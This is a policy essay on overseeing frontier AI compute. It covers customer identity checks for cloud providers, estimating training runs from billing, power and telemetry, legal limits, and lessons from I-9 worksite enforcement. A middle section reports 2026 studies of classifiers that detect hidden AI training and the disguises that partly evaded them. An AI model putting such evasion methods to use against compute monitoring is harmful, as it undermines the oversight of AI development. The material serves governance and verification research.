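Egan and Heim (2023) made the most detailed early proposal for checking compute providers' customers, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They modelled it on the rules for banks, but would apply it only to customers at the frontier of AI.

The threshold would be a total number of operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train models like GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023. The government would review the threshold regularly. Providers would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of it, and would cut off a customer that reached it without passing the check.

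Above the threshold, a provider would collect:

- the company's name, address, tax number and proof of incorporation
- the names of its directors, senior managers and board members
- the name, birth date, nationality, home address and government ID number of key staff and of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25 per cent of it
- a broad description of what the computing is for, and details of anyone to whom the customer will sublet it.

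The provider would check these details against government registries and keep records even of the customers it refused. It would also report to the government any customer that fits a "high-risk" profile. The signs include appearing on a US sanctions or export blacklist, unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern (such as a director's current post at a research institution there), and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.

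Customers would already have given much of this information to their banks. It is harder to verify what customers plan to do without reading their code and data. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud in the mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft said that it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's content. It had always known who the customer was, but it apparently learned about the surveillance from The Guardian.

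### The 2024 proposal and its fate

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a much broader and shallower check. The rule would have required every US company that rents out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of its foreign customers, however little they rented, and to make sure that its foreign resellers did the same. Companies would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

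The proposal rested on two presidential orders. President Trump had ordered the identity checks in January 2021 to combat foreign hackers who rented American servers. The reports on AI training came from Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025. That removed the basis for the reports but not for the identity checks. Commerce had not finalised the rule by then and does not appear to have done so since. The BIS rule of November 2026 requires checks on customers, but mainly on where they are headquartered.

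Egan and Heim suggested combining the two approaches, with a light check for everyone and a thorough one above the threshold. This seems sensible, because a light check alone would have much the same weakness as E-Verify. It could confirm that a company exists, but not who controls it.

### Borrowed identities and shell companies

A shell company exists mainly on paper, but its official record is genuine, like the record behind a borrowed Social Security number. The registry in Delaware or Singapore correctly lists the company, and the named director may be a real person paid to sign forms.

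A shell company is in one respect harder to detect than a borrowed identity, because someone can set one up without using a real person's identity, which leaves no victim to complain. The owner of a borrowed identity may notice strange wages on a tax record and complain, as people did before the Omaha raid.

Ownership rules have gaps too. If five people each own 20 per cent of a company, none reaches the 25 per cent threshold, and the provider has to work out whether one of them controls it. Egan and Heim hoped that a new Treasury rule requiring companies to disclose their owners would help. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so an American shell company no longer has to disclose its owners.

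If a customer rents through a reseller, even a thorough check of the reseller may not reveal who uses the chips. The obvious remedy is for the reseller to give the provider the details of customers above a certain size, although it may fear that the provider will then poach them.

A developer could also open accounts under several names or with several providers, and keep each below the threshold. A single provider might notice that the same bank account pays for three supposedly separate customers. To spot the pattern across companies, competing providers would have to share customer information, which could break antitrust law. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance on this, and encrypted matching that reveals only the names on both providers' customer lists. Government can look for such patterns more easily in hiring, because every E-Verify query goes into a single database. Westat recommended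 searching it for signs of identity fraud.

### Checking a few contracts deeply

The best reason to expect more from compute providers than from employers is that they would have far fewer people to check. Egan and Heim note that a frontier-scale order costs tens of millions of dollars and usually goes through a sales team. A provider could visit the customer's offices, interview its engineers and ask where the money came from. If this cost $100,000 for a $50 million contract, it would add 0.2 per cent to the price. The same proportion of a $30,000 salary is $60, which is too little to investigate a worker in similar depth.

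Funding is also harder to fake than a Social Security card. A worker with a borrowed identity needs no capital, but a month-old company that wants $50 million of computing has to explain who is paying. A rich government could still set up a convincing front company, with real employees and a real product, and a provider's staff might not detect it. Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators do their own spot checks. These would also deal with a provider that avoids looking closely at a profitable customer.

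This advantage shrinks as the threshold falls. The BIS rule applies at roughly 760 H100s. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour, renting that many would cost about $17 million for a year, which is enough to pay for a careful check, but only about $320,000 for a week, which would not justify a $100,000 investigation. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far above their threshold or far below it. That was plausible for GPT-4-sized training runs in 2023, but it is less likely at the BIS threshold, which a medium-sized start-up could reach. Providers would probably need to keep the deepest checks for the largest orders and use quicker ones for the rest.

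### Refusing lawful customers

Providers are most likely to turn away lawful customers when they use the quicker checks. A provider could lose a licence or its next shipment of chips by serving a forbidden company, but would lose only one contract by refusing a small start-up. A cautious provider might therefore refuse a Canadian start-up because its founders were born in China, although the BIS rule does not forbid serving it. Large customers are less likely to be wrongly refused, because they bring in enough money to justify a more thorough check.

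Some of Egan and Heim's warning signs could encourage this, since they concern the personal ties of directors and board members. Egan and Heim intended such signs to trigger a report, not an automatic refusal, and they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of American clouds. But a provider that has just reported a customer as high-risk may not want to keep serving that customer.

AI developers have already adopted broad exclusions of this kind. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its models to any company more than half owned by companies from places it does not serve, including China, wherever the buyer operates. It later shut off access to two models after an ambiguous letter from the Commerce Department, which also suggests that firms will give up lawful business when a rule is unclear. Neither case involves renting chips, and there seems to be no survey of how often cloud companies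 refuse customers because of their nationality.

As a precaution, a law could require providers to ask every customer above the threshold the same questions, and to give a refused customer the reason and a chance to correct mistakes, as E-Verify is supposed to do for workers. Regulators could also copy GAO's paired test by having two similar start-ups, with founders of different origins, ask the same providers for the same chips. GAO had no comparable measurements from before 1986 to use as a baseline, but the BIS rule is still new, so regulators may have time to collect providers' sales records from before it.

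## Measuring a training run from a provider's records

A provider that knows who its customer is may still not know what the customer is doing with the chips. An auditor would want to know how much computing each customer used and whether any of it went into a large training run. Heim and colleagues call measuring the amount *compute accounting* and identifying the kind of work *workload classification*. A provider's ordinary business records are enough for compute accounting. Workload classification is harder, and researchers have only recently tested it thoroughly against customers who try to disguise their work.

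### What the provider already sees

Heim and colleagues drew on published privacy policies and six interviews with cloud companies to work out what providers record:

| Record | Does the provider keep it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Usually, to keep the system running | Partly, at some cost in efficiency |
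| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, at some cost in efficiency |
| The customer's code, data and settings | No | – |

Customers can hardly falsify the billing records, because the provider allocates the chips. An auditor would therefore start with those records, much as ICE compares a firm's payroll with its I-9 forms. The provider owns a known number of chips, and each can run for 2,160 hours in any 90-day period. If the provider neither billed a chip's hours to a customer nor left the chip idle, someone else used it, perhaps the provider's own AI team.

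### From chip-hours to FLOP

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of chips by the hours the customer had them, their top speed and the share of that speed the customer probably achieved. A chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly that of an H100, would perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40 per cent of full speed. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP would take 250 billion chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A developer would need about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days. At the illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour, it would owe the provider about $174 million.

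The 40 per cent is the least certain number here. Heim and colleagues estimate that the same job would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent. With a top speed of 10¹⁵, 34 per cent works out at only about 38,000 chips, so they presumably assumed a slower chip. Billing records show how long a customer had the chips, but not how much of their top speed the customer used. If the provider assumes 40 per cent and the customer achieved 20, the estimate will be twice the true figure. The provider could get a better estimate from the chips' performance counters, which count the instructions each chip has carried out. Without those, it could make a rougher estimate from power consumption or network traffic.

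Even a crude ceiling rules out most customers. A customer running 500 of these chips at full speed for 90 days could perform only 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations, under 4 per cent of 10²⁶. The ceiling is much less informative about the remaining customers. One that rented 32,000 chips for 90 days might have trained a single model with 10²⁶ operations, trained ten models with a tenth as much each, or spent the whole time answering questions from the public.

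An auditor converts the export rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP into trillions of operations a second by dividing it by the bit length. For the 16-bit numbers that AI developers often use in training, the result is 750,000 trillion operations a second, the speed of 750 of the chips in the example. (The earlier figure of 760 uses the H100's exact speed.) In 90 days at 40 per cent of full speed, those chips could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fortieth of 10²⁶. At that rate, they would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

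The conversion also depends on the number format. The H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Its TPP stays the same, because half the bit length cancels out double the speed. But the number of operations doubles, to about 4.7 × 10²⁴ in this case. An auditor comparing a FLOP threshold with a TPP threshold would have to ask which format the customer used.

Executive Order 14110 also set a capacity threshold. It required companies to report any computing cluster that had a fast enough internal network and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, the capacity of 100,000 of the example chips and about 130 times the export threshold. A cluster that size could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. One a third as large could do so in under 90 days, and no one would have had to report it. The order's threshold was so much higher because it was meant to identify the largest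 clusters, whereas BIS wants to keep certain companies from getting much compute at all.

Heim and colleagues want providers to track the rate of computing as well as the total, because a customer could keep its total low at each provider by splitting a run between them.

### Telling training from inference

A frontier training run looks unusual from outside. According to Heim and colleagues (2024), it occupies tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load. The chips exchange data in regular patterns as they combine their results, but little data enters or leaves the data centre. An inference service, by contrast, receives questions and sends back answers all day.

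They suggest that a provider first list the few hardware set-ups it sells that could handle a frontier run. It would record examples of known workloads on each one and use them to build a classifier, which could be simple rules or a machine-learning program. Customers renting those set-ups would declare their workload. The provider would compare the declaration with the classifier's result and question the customer if the two did not match or the result was inconclusive. The declaration resembles the worker's statement on Form I-9, except that the provider has some independent evidence to check it against.

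Researchers trained an earlier classifier on a public dataset of more than 3,000 workloads, and it reached 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when the consequence is a report to the government. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are frontier training runs. A classifier that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would flag nine or ten of those runs, along with about 50 other jobs, so more than four in five of its warnings would be false. Such a warning is reason enough to call the customer, but not to cut off its access to chips.

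### What researchers tested in 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review published in April 2026, noted that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers on workloads designed to fool them, but three teams have since done so.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. They took each reading once a second, which did not noticeably slow the chips down. Reading more detailed counters instead adds at least 1,200 per cent to the running time. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, from a laptop GPU to Nvidia's B200. Their classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time about whether a workload was training. It wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work as training, so false warnings remain a problem.

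The method works partly because training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. Inference passes data through the model once to produce each piece of output. Training must also work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust its numbers, which takes about twice as much computation as the first pass. A customer can spread out the energy use or mix training with other work, but can't avoid using the energy.

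Rahman and Tajdari also tried to evade their own classifier. It did worst, at between 43 and 87 per cent, on disguises that were new to it and that they had designed after studying how an earlier version worked. On servers with several data-centre chips, it still caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training, apparently because traffic between the chips reveals the training. This is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips, but their largest test used eight.

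Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured power from outside the chip. They put a probe on a single Nvidia H200 and took 930 five-second recordings, at ten million readings a second, of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. They could separate training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy. The step that updates the model's weights was especially easy to recognise. But fitting a probe to every chip in a large data centre would be a big job, so an inspector would probably have to settle for one meter per building or rack of servers.

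Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied that case. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in step. The rhythm drifts because every chip has to wait for the slowest, so the researchers adapted a sonar method for tracking drifting signals. It needs only two power readings a second. With five minutes of data, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise they found hid the training in most five-minute samples, but with a whole day of data the method still detected at least 87 per cent of the runs that used it.

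In small-scale experiments, a developer using that disguise also needed between 93 and 267 per cent more compute to train an equally good model. If the same were true at the frontier, the run in the worked example would need between 62,000 and 118,000 chips instead of 32,000. Hiding the run from the power meter would therefore make the developer's bill two to four times as large, which a provider would find easier to notice.

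However, Kimpson and colleagues tested their method only on simulated power data. The meter also responds to any work with a similar rhythm, not just training. None of the three teams tested its method on a real cluster near frontier size. The large cloud companies could run such a test fairly easily, since they have the clusters and know what many of the jobs are.

### When the inspector does not trust the provider

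A cloud company can rely on its chips' readings to monitor a customer, because the customer does not control the hardware. But when Google trains its own models, its engineers could alter the readings before passing them to the government, so the government can't rely on them as much.

One response, which the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, is for chips to log their own activity in records that their owner cannot change and an inspector can examine afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a way to check such records, in which a data centre that both sides trust would repeat a sample of a declared workload to confirm that it took place.

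This hardware needs more development than the classifiers do. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would require readings that the owner cannot forge, a signed channel to send them through, and a guarantee that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. They leave open whether anyone can build hardware that meets these requirements. The outside power meter avoids the problem, because inspectors could clamp it to the building's supply cable and seal it.

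*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also points out that an owner can prove it has not done a large training run by showing either that its chips are incapable of one or that it used them for something else. To do the first, the owner could divide its chips into small groups linked by slow connections. Each group could still serve customers, but the groups could not share training results fast enough to work on one model. This would suit a data centre built for inference, but would not work for one that also trains models legitimately.

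To show that it used the chips for something else, the owner would have to account for enough chip-hours that too few remained for a forbidden run. A company with 100,000 of the example chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 69 million, so the company would have to account for about 68 per cent of its hours. A large cloud business could probably do that from its customer bills, but this gets much harder as the forbidden run gets smaller.

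### How a threshold goes stale

A FLOP threshold measures effort, while the law is really concerned with what the finished model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the improvement at about sixfold a year. If a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and that rate continues, the worked example changes as follows:

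| To train an equally able model | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours | 69 million | 12 million | 1.9 million |
| Chips, for 90 days | 32,000 | 5,400 | 890 |
| Cost at $2.50 per chip-hour | $174 million | $29 million | $4.8 million |
| Hours a 100,000-chip owner must account for | 68% | 95% | 99% |

After two years the run needs barely more chips than the export threshold allows, and a few weeks later it would fall below the threshold. The company with 100,000 chips would have to explain 99 per cent of its hours, but even the best classifier in the 2026 tests wrongly flagged 3 per cent of innocent work. The table assumes today's chips, so faster ones would reduce its numbers further.

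The sixfold figure is an outside estimate of the average gain, and the next two years may be different. If the gains were only threefold a year, the run would still need about 3,600 chips after two years. The leading developers also keep many of their methods secret, so a newcomer may be a year or more behind. This delay matters for policy. backslashN mentions one plan that would have made algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that governments would be monitoring every cluster big enough to use them. That assumption would not hold for long if the table's figures are right.

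Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10²⁶ FLOP suggests that the problem already affects frontier models. The figure apparently covers all of training, since backslashN reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed it includes the later stages, in which the developer refines a model after its initial training on text. Several Claude models therefore did not follow the pattern that Heim and colleagues expected in 2024, in which each new generation of models would need about ten times as much compute as the last and a threshold set just above existing models would cover the next ones.

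### Lower thresholds

The obvious remedy is a lower threshold. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that McCandlish said Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers since June 2026. The company had supported California's SB 53, which has a threshold of 10²⁶, as a starting point. McCandlish also said that relying on the higher threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes its training is more efficient than theirs. Anthropic deserves some credit for requesting a rule likely to cover more of its own models, even though large companies can usually afford regulation better than small ones.

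The new threshold would match the European Union's. In the worked example, it would cover a run on 3,200 chips for 90 days. But if algorithmic progress brings sixfold gains in efficiency each year, it would offset a tenfold cut in the threshold in about 15 months. A legislature that wanted to keep covering models with the same abilities would have to let a regulator lower the threshold every year, or write the reductions into the law in advance.

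Each reduction in the threshold covers more customers, many of them harmless, and makes thorough identity checks harder to afford. It also brings the threshold closer to the size of ordinary commercial and scientific jobs, so more of the classifier's warnings would be false. Anthropic's proposal limits these problems by applying only to large developers. That is sensible for a safety rule, but it would miss the unknown developers that providers are supposed to help find.

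### Measures other than FLOP

IT之家 reports that McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up AI research. Capability tests address the danger much more directly than a FLOP count, and better algorithms do not make them obsolete in the same way. But a provider has no access to the model, so it can't run them, and the full results come only after the developer has used the compute. Testers are also having trouble keeping up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a study by the independent evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of software task a model can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A threshold based on test scores would therefore need regular updates too.

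Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, is somewhere between a measure of effort and a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits to it and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. A provider also would not see the figure, because it is in the developer's files.

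A different approach is to limit the compute a company uses to improve its models, instead of the size of any single run. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define what would count. They would rather include some harmless work than leave out work that speeds up progress, and they are willing to ignore anything that uses little compute. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, partly because they want companies to be free to use their remaining compute on safety.

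The definition they reject is the only one a provider could apply from its bills alone. Any narrower definition requires someone to sort a company's work into categories, and a power reading cannot show whether an experiment was meant to make a model safer or more capable. The developer knows the experiment's purpose, but has a stake in how it is classified.

This makes reporting by developers hard to avoid. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how the company divides its compute, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its AI agents. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor these measures. Amazon's and Google's bills could help check the total compute, and a classifier could test whether the share Anthropic reports as inference looks like inference. Neither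 check would show whether Anthropic had labelled a training experiment correctly, so checking those labels would depend on the outside evaluators with access to the company.

### Confidentiality and the Constitution

Customers trust cloud companies with training data and finished models that may be worth billions of dollars. The large providers promise not to look at this material without permission, unless the law requires it. They also let customers encrypt their files and keep the keys, and offer *confidential computing*, in which the hardware processes data in a sealed area that the provider's engineers can't read.

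In *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Lu (2025) argues that how much a US law could make providers disclose depends mainly on whether the government wants objective usage figures or something more intrusive. Lu thinks a duty to report the amount of computing, its timing and the customer's payment details would probably survive a legal challenge, but a duty to open encrypted files, or to judge what a customer's model might do, could well fail.

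The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the amendment does not protect the phone numbers a person dials, because the caller has passed them to the phone company, which records them for its own business. Chip-hours are similar, since a provider can't bill a customer without them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), however, the Court protected phone location records even though a phone company held them, which suggests that customers who store data with a cloud company do not automatically give up all privacy in it. Lu compares encrypted training data to the contents of a locked container, but the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption does not create a right to privacy, because it is more like writing in a foreign language. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

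Whether the Fourth Amendment applies also depends on who decides to search. Courts have let technology companies scan customers' files for images of child abuse and report what they find, because the companies chose to scan. If a law ordered a cloud company to search its customers' training data, a court might treat the company as an agent of the government and apply the Fourth Amendment to the search.

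The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including disclosures by companies. Under a test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require a business to disclose facts if they are uncontroversial and the duty is not too burdensome. A requirement to list chips and hours should pass this test. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have gone further by making providers report foreign customers' large models that could help with cyberattacks. Lu doubts that such a report is purely factual, because a provider would have to judge what the model could do, possibly without being able to see it.

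Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would be compelled speech. This is the least certain part of the argument. Courts have held that computer code can be speech, but many distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function. In the best-known dispute, in 2016, the FBI demanded that Apple write software to bypass the security of a gunman's iPhone, then got into the phone another way before the courts had fully resolved the question. A more practical reason for a legislature to avoid such a demand is that foreign customers would probably switch to other providers.

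Workload classifiers start from an objective measurement, such as the power a chip draws, but the conclusion that a customer is training a model is an estimate that may be wrong. Lu warns that a court might also find a duty too burdensome if providers had to develop new tools to examine their customers' training. It would be safer for the law to require only figures that providers already collect. The regulator would then run the classifier, decide whom to question, and be responsible for any false warnings.

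Even usage figures are sensitive. AI companies generally keep the compute behind each model secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic would lose some competitive advantage by publishing its figures, according to IT之家. A detailed log could show competitors when a company started a large run and how big it was. This is a reason for providers to send the figures to a regulator with a duty of secrecy instead of publishing them, and for the regulator to ask for details only about customers near the threshold.

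Confidential computing might eventually let regulators check one fact about a workload, such as whether the customer ran a required safety test or avoided a certain dataset, while the hardware keeps everything else sealed. The H100 already has the basic confidential computing feature. But in 2024 Heim and colleagues reported that nobody had fully validated its use for such checks in working data centres, and they thought it was less well explored for training than for finished models.

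## Setting penalties and keeping up inspections

Usage records will not stop a provider from breaking the rules unless inspectors read them and a breach costs more than it earns. The usual estimate of a breach's cost is the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. A firm that cares only about money will obey a rule if that cost is greater than its gain from breaking it. If a breach earns $10,000 and one offender in ten pays, the penalty has to be above $100,000. If only one in a thousand pays, it has to be above $10 million.

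### An employer's odds

The 2014 report by the DHS Office of Inspector General has enough figures to do this calculation for employers in fiscal years 2009 to 2012:

| Fiscal 2009 to 2012 | |
|---|---|
| I-9 inspections | about 9,140 |
| US firms with employees (2010) | 5.7 million |
| Share of firms inspected each year | 0.04% |
| Fines that ICE proposed | $52.7 million |
| Fines that ICE imposed | $31.2 million |
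| Fines imposed, per firm per year | $1.37 |
| Funding for worksite enforcement | $531 million |

At the rate ICE was inspecting firms, it would take about 2,500 years to inspect each one once. Suppose an employer saves a dollar an hour, or $2,000 a year, by knowingly hiring an unauthorised worker. With a 1 in 2,500 chance of an inspection each year, the fine would have to be $5 million per worker to cancel out the saving. The maximum fine for a first offence at the time was $3,200.

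The average is misleading because ICE acts on tips and headquarters initiatives instead of choosing firms at random. A slaughterhouse that many disgruntled workers have left is therefore much more likely to be inspected than a dentist's surgery. If half of the inspections went to the 1 per cent of firms most likely to attract a tip, each of those firms would have a 2 per cent chance of inspection each year. The necessary fine would then drop to $100,000 per worker, which is still about 30 times the maximum.

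Fines are also only part of what an employer can lose. The figures for criminal fines and forfeitures in *Immigration-Related Worksite Enforcement* (Bruno, 2015) add up to $89 million over the same four years, nearly three times the civil fines. That total includes seized property and back pay for workers. An employer may also lose much of its workforce, as American Apparel did, apparently without paying a fine. For a firm in an industry that ICE watches, these risks probably matter more than the $1.37.

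Nobody knows how many employers ICE's warnings and fines deterred. The inspector general found that the agency had not determined whether they improved compliance.

### Discounts and local habits

Employers could usually bargain over their fines. ICE reduced the fine in 793 of 1,174 final orders, and the total fell by about 40 per cent between proposal and final order. One employer got its fine reduced from $4.87 million to $1.05 million. ICE's published results did not reflect some of these reductions. The agency reported $29.8 million of fines for fiscal 2012, when its own finance centre had recorded $12.7 million.

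The outcome also depended on where the employer was. The inspector general compared 692 inspections by five field offices:

| Field office | Ended in a fine | Ended in a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago and Denver | about 31% | about 31% |
| Los Angeles | about 7% | 55% |
| Miami | about 7% | 41% |
| New Orleans | about 7% | 78% |

ICE attributed the differences between offices to local priorities, resources and economic conditions, and rejected a recommendation to enforce more consistency. Some variation is reasonable, since Denver and Miami have different employers. But two of the offices had made up their own rules. Staff in Miami considered whether a fine would put the firm out of business and what they thought of the owners' character. Los Angeles sometimes gave warnings instead of fines under $10,000. It also gave only a warning to an employer with errors on 80 per cent of its forms,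 although ICE's guide generally called for a fine above 50 per cent.

A warning is useful only if inspectors return to check on the employer. The inspector general examined 65 warnings and found that 48 had no date for a second inspection, though ICE's guidance required one.

The inspector general later reviewed cases from the end of the Obama administration and the start of Trump's first term, and found similar problems. According to Fronteras Desk's *Inspector General Finds Inconsistencies In ICE I-9 Enforcement* (2021), agents had cut some fines by up to 58 per cent without properly recording why, and had not followed up most of the warnings in the sample. Because its guide was out of date, ICE had also sent more than one in five employers a letter telling them they had passed, even though their forms contained violations.

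### Inspections from 2009 to 2024

The number of inspections has gone up and down with the politics of immigration. Costa (2025), in *Immigration enforcement and the workplace*, traces it up to fiscal 2024, and The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Never seen anything like this’* (2026) gives the figure for 2018:

| Fiscal year | I-9 inspections | Share of 5.7 million firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2012, yearly average | 2,285 | 0.04% |
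| 2013 | 3,127 | 0.05% |
| 2018 | 5,981 | 0.10% |
| 2019 | 6,456 | 0.11% |
| 2021 | 203 | 0.004% |
| Highest year, 2021 to 2024 | 624 | 0.01% |

The number of inspections fell by more than half in Obama's second term, then more than quadrupled between 2016 and 2018 under Trump. It collapsed around the time Biden took office. The pandemic may partly explain the low number in 2021, but it does not explain why inspections stayed below a tenth of their peak until 2024.

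Fines were just as erratic before 2009. According to Bruno, the government issued 312 final orders in fiscal 2000, ten in 2004 and none in 2006, after moving investigators to national security work following the September 2001 attacks. An employer planning several years ahead could reasonably expect any crackdown to end.

### The second Trump administration

Reports disagree about whether employers have had more to fear since January 2025. The lawyers Stigall and O'Quinn write in *Inside Year One* (2026) that ICE reportedly sent out more than 5,200 audit notices through 2025. Michael Davis, an immigration lawyer in Minnesota, told the Star Tribune that his firm had gone from a few workplace cases a year to several a week. Many involved small businesses, and two had each been fined about $100,000 for paperwork errors alone.

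*Employers face little risk from Trump's aggressive immigration enforcement* (Smith, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion in the same month. Lawyers for employers told Smith that scrutiny seemed to have eased since September 2025, when a raid on a Hyundai plant in Georgia caused a diplomatic row. Smith found no major cases against employers. The Department of Homeland Security disputed this and called worksite enforcement a "cornerstone" of its work, but the example it gave was a raid on a marijuana farm.

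Both accounts could be true. ICE may be sending thousands of notices while rarely accusing employers of knowingly hiring unauthorised workers, which is much harder to prove. Minnesota may also be unusual, since immigration agents were especially active there that winter. ICE gave the Star Tribune no national totals for 2025, so the 5,200 figure is hard to check. If the figure is right, ICE was auditing at close to the 2018 rate but reaching fewer than one firm in a thousand.

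According to Bloomberg Government's *ICE Raises the Stakes for Employers’ I-9 Compliance Failures* (2026), new ICE guidance removes the ten business days that employers had to correct most minor paperwork mistakes. Fines range from $288 to $2,861 per form. ICE has not said when it will start applying the guidance to fines. Lawyers expect employers to challenge it because ICE abandoned a practice of almost thirty years without issuing a formal rule.

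The change makes careless employers pay more, but it hardly affects those that knowingly hire unauthorised workers and whose paperwork looks in order. Bloomberg Government's main example is a proposed $24 million fine for Walmart. ICE objected that the company's electronic records did not show that employees had logged in and signed the forms themselves. One faulty computer system can produce thousands of violations at once, so such cases bring in large fines for little work, though $24 million is less than half an hour of sales for Walmart.

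A compute regulator could easily make the same mistake, because it would be simpler to fine a cloud company for thousands of badly formatted usage logs than to show that it had ignored signs of a forbidden training run. Ignoring those signs should carry the larger penalty.

### Operation Vanguard

Inspections can also lose political support within a single administration, as they did in Nebraska in 1999. The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), ICE's predecessor, had been raiding the state's meatpacking plants one at a time. New unauthorised workers soon took the empty jobs, and INS officials concluded that employers treated the raids as a cost of doing business, according to Government Executive's *Immigration Overload* (2000). Nebraska's members of Congress summoned senior INS officials to demand tougher enforcement.

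The INS responded with Operation Vanguard, which it announced in autumn 1998. It collected employee records from meatpackers across the state, compared them with Social Security and other databases, and asked workers with discrepancies to come to an interview. It covered the whole industry at once so that workers could not simply move to another plant, and it planned to repeat the check every three months. This cost less than raids. The packers asked the INS to start more slowly and to change the operation's original name, Operation Prime Beef, but it agreed only to change the name.

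In the first round, the INS found 4,441 discrepancies in about 24,000 records (Bacon's count is slightly higher). About 1,000 workers came in and explained theirs, and agents arrested another 34. The remaining 3,400 or so did not turn up. These figures suggest that the industry lost about 14 per cent of its workers, some of whom had already changed jobs before the INS finished collecting the records. Critics put the loss at a quarter or even a third.

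In February 1999 Nebraska's congressional delegation complained that the INS would not be tough enough on the workers it found. By May the delegation's members were criticising the operation itself, because slaughter lines had slowed and cattle growers, already suffering from low prices, feared for their sales. Ben Nelson, who had just left office as governor, said the programme "kicks agriculture right in the shins". Meatpacking executives formed an alliance with the Latino activists they usually fought, and the packer IBP took an Omaha priest to Washington to lobby.

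The INS was also criticised for being too soft. At a hearing in July, recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Immigration and Naturalization Service's Interior Enforcement Strategy* (2000), the Republican chairman, Lamar Smith, complained that its new approach avoided deporting people. Robert Bach of the INS replied that, according to GAO, the agency could double or triple its resources at current rates without significantly affecting employers. He wanted methods that achieved far more for the same effort, and Vanguard was the INS's best example of one.

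The INS halted Vanguard soon afterwards because of the political reaction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump’s crackdown focuses on people in the U.S. illegally* (2017). Mark Reed, the official in charge, recalled that the politicians who had asked for tougher enforcement now told him he was "pulling the fabric of their community apart". Government Executive reported closer to the time that the INS still hoped to expand to restaurants, hotels and other states, but that the Social Security Administration was holding it up over worries about sharing private data, so politics was probably not the only cause. But Vanguard lost its supporters because it was effective enough to hurt them, and it united packers, growers and activists against the INS in a way that raids never had.

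### Enough inspectors for every provider

A compute regulator could inspect every large provider every year. In the United States the job might well go to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which already enforces the rule on remote access. Its head told Congress in July that BIS had 299 enforcement positions and $122 million to pay for them in fiscal 2026 (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). Only 25 of its enforcement officials worked abroad. BIS enforcement officials cover all kinds of controlled exports, not just AI chips. The bureau's earlier *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put the average load at 26 cases and 19 leads per agent.

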